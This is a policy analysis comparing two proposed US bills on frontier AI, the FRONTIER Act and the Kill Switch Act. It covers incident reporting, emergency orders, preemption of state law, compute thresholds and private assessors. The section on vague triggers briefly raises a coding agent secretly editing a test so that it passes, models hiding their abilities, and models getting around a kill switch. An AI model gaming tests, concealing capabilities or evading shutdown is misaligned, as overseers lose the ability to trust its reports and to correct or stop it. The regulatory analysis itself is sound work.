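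The bill would not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion any sooner. Even if OpenAI had known everything on 13 July, the last day of the intrusion, the bill's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 28 July, a week after the company told the public. On the same assumption, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the breach.

The FRONTIER Act fits this incident better than California's law does. It lists loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is injured or it happens during a test, and it covers internal use. California's law was already in force, but it counts loss of control only when death or injury results, so it probably did not require a report. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have been harder to justify, because the secretary would have had to find an imminent risk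 of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

Officials could not easily close the gap left by the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing. The bill requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but the definition of a covered incident is written into the bill itself. Congress would have to amend it to remove the exclusion.

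### The June letter under the FRONTIER Act

The Kill Switch Act would not have helped with Anthropic's Fable 5 either. The incidents it covers involve a system acting against its developer's intentions, while the June dispute was about people getting past the model's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act covers that danger, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving help with a cyberweapon that is not publicly available.

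The bill exempts information that the public can get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic therefore could not have relied on its finding that weaker models could produce the same exploit, though it might have been able to rely on its point that the vulnerabilities were already known.

Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic which practices created the risk and what would end the order. At a hearing, it would also have had to give Anthropic all the information behind the decision. That is most of what Anthropic lacked in June. But the suspension lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before any court was allowed to review the evidence. The public also might not have learned the reasons, because the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

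The bill also tries to stop officials from bypassing its procedure. Its section on emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. This addresses the worry that officials would keep writing letters because they are easier. However, the protection depends on the reason an official gives. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models. A future secretary could give that reason again, call it an ordinary export-control matter, and leave the courts to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive.

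Another safeguard gives the department a reason not to publish its assessment methods. Before making a finding, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using the department's published methods, but only if it has published any, so the department would have more freedom if it never published them.

### State law and the bills' prospects

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Supporters want companies to follow one national standard. Opponents object that states would lose laws they have already passed in return for federal duties that may take years to start.

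Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the sponsors' earlier draft would turn the floor set by state law into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the provision. After the bill appeared, the group added that the bill's limits on state law would apply at once, while the market for outside assessments would take years to develop.

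The text largely supports that complaint. Large developers would have a year to publish their risk frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. The largest developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after the department had licensed one with the capacity to take them on. Since the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, that requirement would start in about a year and a half at the earliest. Congress could remove the gap by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one began.

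Trahan has since moved closer to her critics' position. Broadband Breakfast reports that she released a summary on 19 November of a revised bill that would keep state laws that protect people more than the bill would, and override only weaker ones. A week later, she had not published the new text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

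Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its session ends on 3 January 2027. If their bills haven't passed by then, he and Trahan will have to reintroduce them. Both should have more influence in the new Congress, where Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to override a veto or to reach the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan support on some AI questions but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

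### Keeping a law up to date

The simplest way to keep a law up to date is to let an agency change its thresholds. California's expert working group recommended adaptable thresholds in June 2025, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). SB 53 takes a cautious version of this approach. The state's technology department advises the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, which keeps elected legislators in charge but means the law does not change until they act.

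The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and the Commission can raise or lower that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. This protects smaller developers as computing power gets cheaper, but training methods also improve. At the rate Epoch AI's researchers estimated, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years, and the department could not lower the threshold to cover models that reach it with fewer operations.

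The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million, roughly the cost of training GPT-4. As computing prices fall, that sum will buy more operations, so developers will be able to build more capable systems without being covered. The agency could correct this in its yearly update, but it might not finish it on time. By Cato's count, the median federal rule takes more than a year, so an agency following the ordinary procedure would often still be working on one year's definitions when the next were due.

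Codes of practice supply details that a statute leaves out. In Europe, independent experts drafted a code for general-purpose models with comments from companies and other groups, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A code can change faster than a statute and contain more technical detail. Critics worry that the companies that can send the most staff to the meetings will have the most influence over it. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but they must still comply with the act and show that they do in some other way.

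A sunset clause in the sponsors' June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have ended both the duties on developers and the limits on state law after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill as introduced has no such end date for its limits on state law. The group has a good case, because the joint expiry would have given both sides a reason to negotiate. Companies that disliked having several state laws would have wanted a renewal, and people who wanted stricter rules could have asked for something in return. But a deadlocked Congress would have let the federal safeguards lapse too.

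A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a list of laws. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Under either bill, the companies that want to build would have the strongest reason to seek a permanent law. But a minority that preferred the pause could prolong it by blocking that law. The delay could be long, since Congress took 17 years to replace the export-control act that expired in 2001. A fixed end date for the pause would limit that danger but also reduce the pressure on the companies.

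Governments can also draft agreements before a crisis and leave them unsigned until they are needed. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that governments usually respond to crises with existing plans rather than new ones. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was ready years before enough countries agreed, so they could finish the amendment fairly quickly once they did. Chatham House advises governments to settle the main obligations in advance, divide the text into parts they can adapt to the crisis, and use existing enforcement bodies. It also recommends emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny.

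A draft may prepare governments for the wrong crisis, though writing it in separate parts reduces that risk. Chatham House admits that its use would still depend on political will. A ready text can't create that will, but it removes months of negotiation once leaders want to act.

### Vague triggers, untested switches, capture and small firms

The triggers in both federal bills are vague. Under the Kill Switch Act, a system escapes control when it pursues an unintended goal, and the bill requires no minimum harm. A coding agent that passes a test by secretly editing it could qualify. Any order must be proportionate, so officials could hardly shut down a model over that, but the company would have to obey an order before disputing its proportionality. The FRONTIER Act requires the possibility of far greater harm, but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one.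 A model can pose a risk today of a disaster years away, so "imminent" may restrict the secretary less than it seems to.

FindLaw asks how anyone would know that a model was hiding its abilities if it hid them well. The bill does not address this, and a trigger that depends on noticing concealment will tend to catch the systems that hide their abilities poorly. Outside testing would help more than a longer list of incidents.

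Shutdown may not work as planned. DW reports concerns that models may one day get around a kill switch, and notes that the act would still rely on the cooperation of private companies. The bill requires the ability to shut a system down but does not expressly require drills, though the agency could add them to its rules. Without drills, the first full test might come during a real emergency. The June suspension showed that a willing developer can cut off its users, but it did not show that the developer can stop a model that resists.

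A shutdown can also harm businesses that depend on the model, a problem raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill would require the agency to consider less drastic responses, such as limiting a system's speed, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Supporters say reliable controls will help the industry. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares them to brakes, which let people drive faster.

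Capture, in which an industry gains influence over those who oversee it, is most likely in the FRONTIER Act's system of private assessors. The largest developers would choose and pay a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. An assessor that displeases its client may lose the contract, a problem that also affected credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends private assessors as more agile than a federal regulator. The bill also requires assessors to show that they are independent of the industry, and lets the government revoke their licences. Its best protection is that developers would have to show their assessors unredacted material, whereas METR has had to negotiate what it may see and disclose. Having a government office assign the assessors would remove more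 of the conflict of interest, because developers could no longer choose a lenient one.

The bills are designed to spare small firms. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies below its revenue limit and those that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The FRONTIER Act requires audits and published frameworks only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. It requires private assessors only for those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that these thresholds let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary paperwork.

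Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A laboratory with $10 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and fall outside the Kill Switch Act altogether. Under the FRONTIER Act it would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not need an audit or an assessor. Spending on AI development would be a better test for the audit and assessor requirements.
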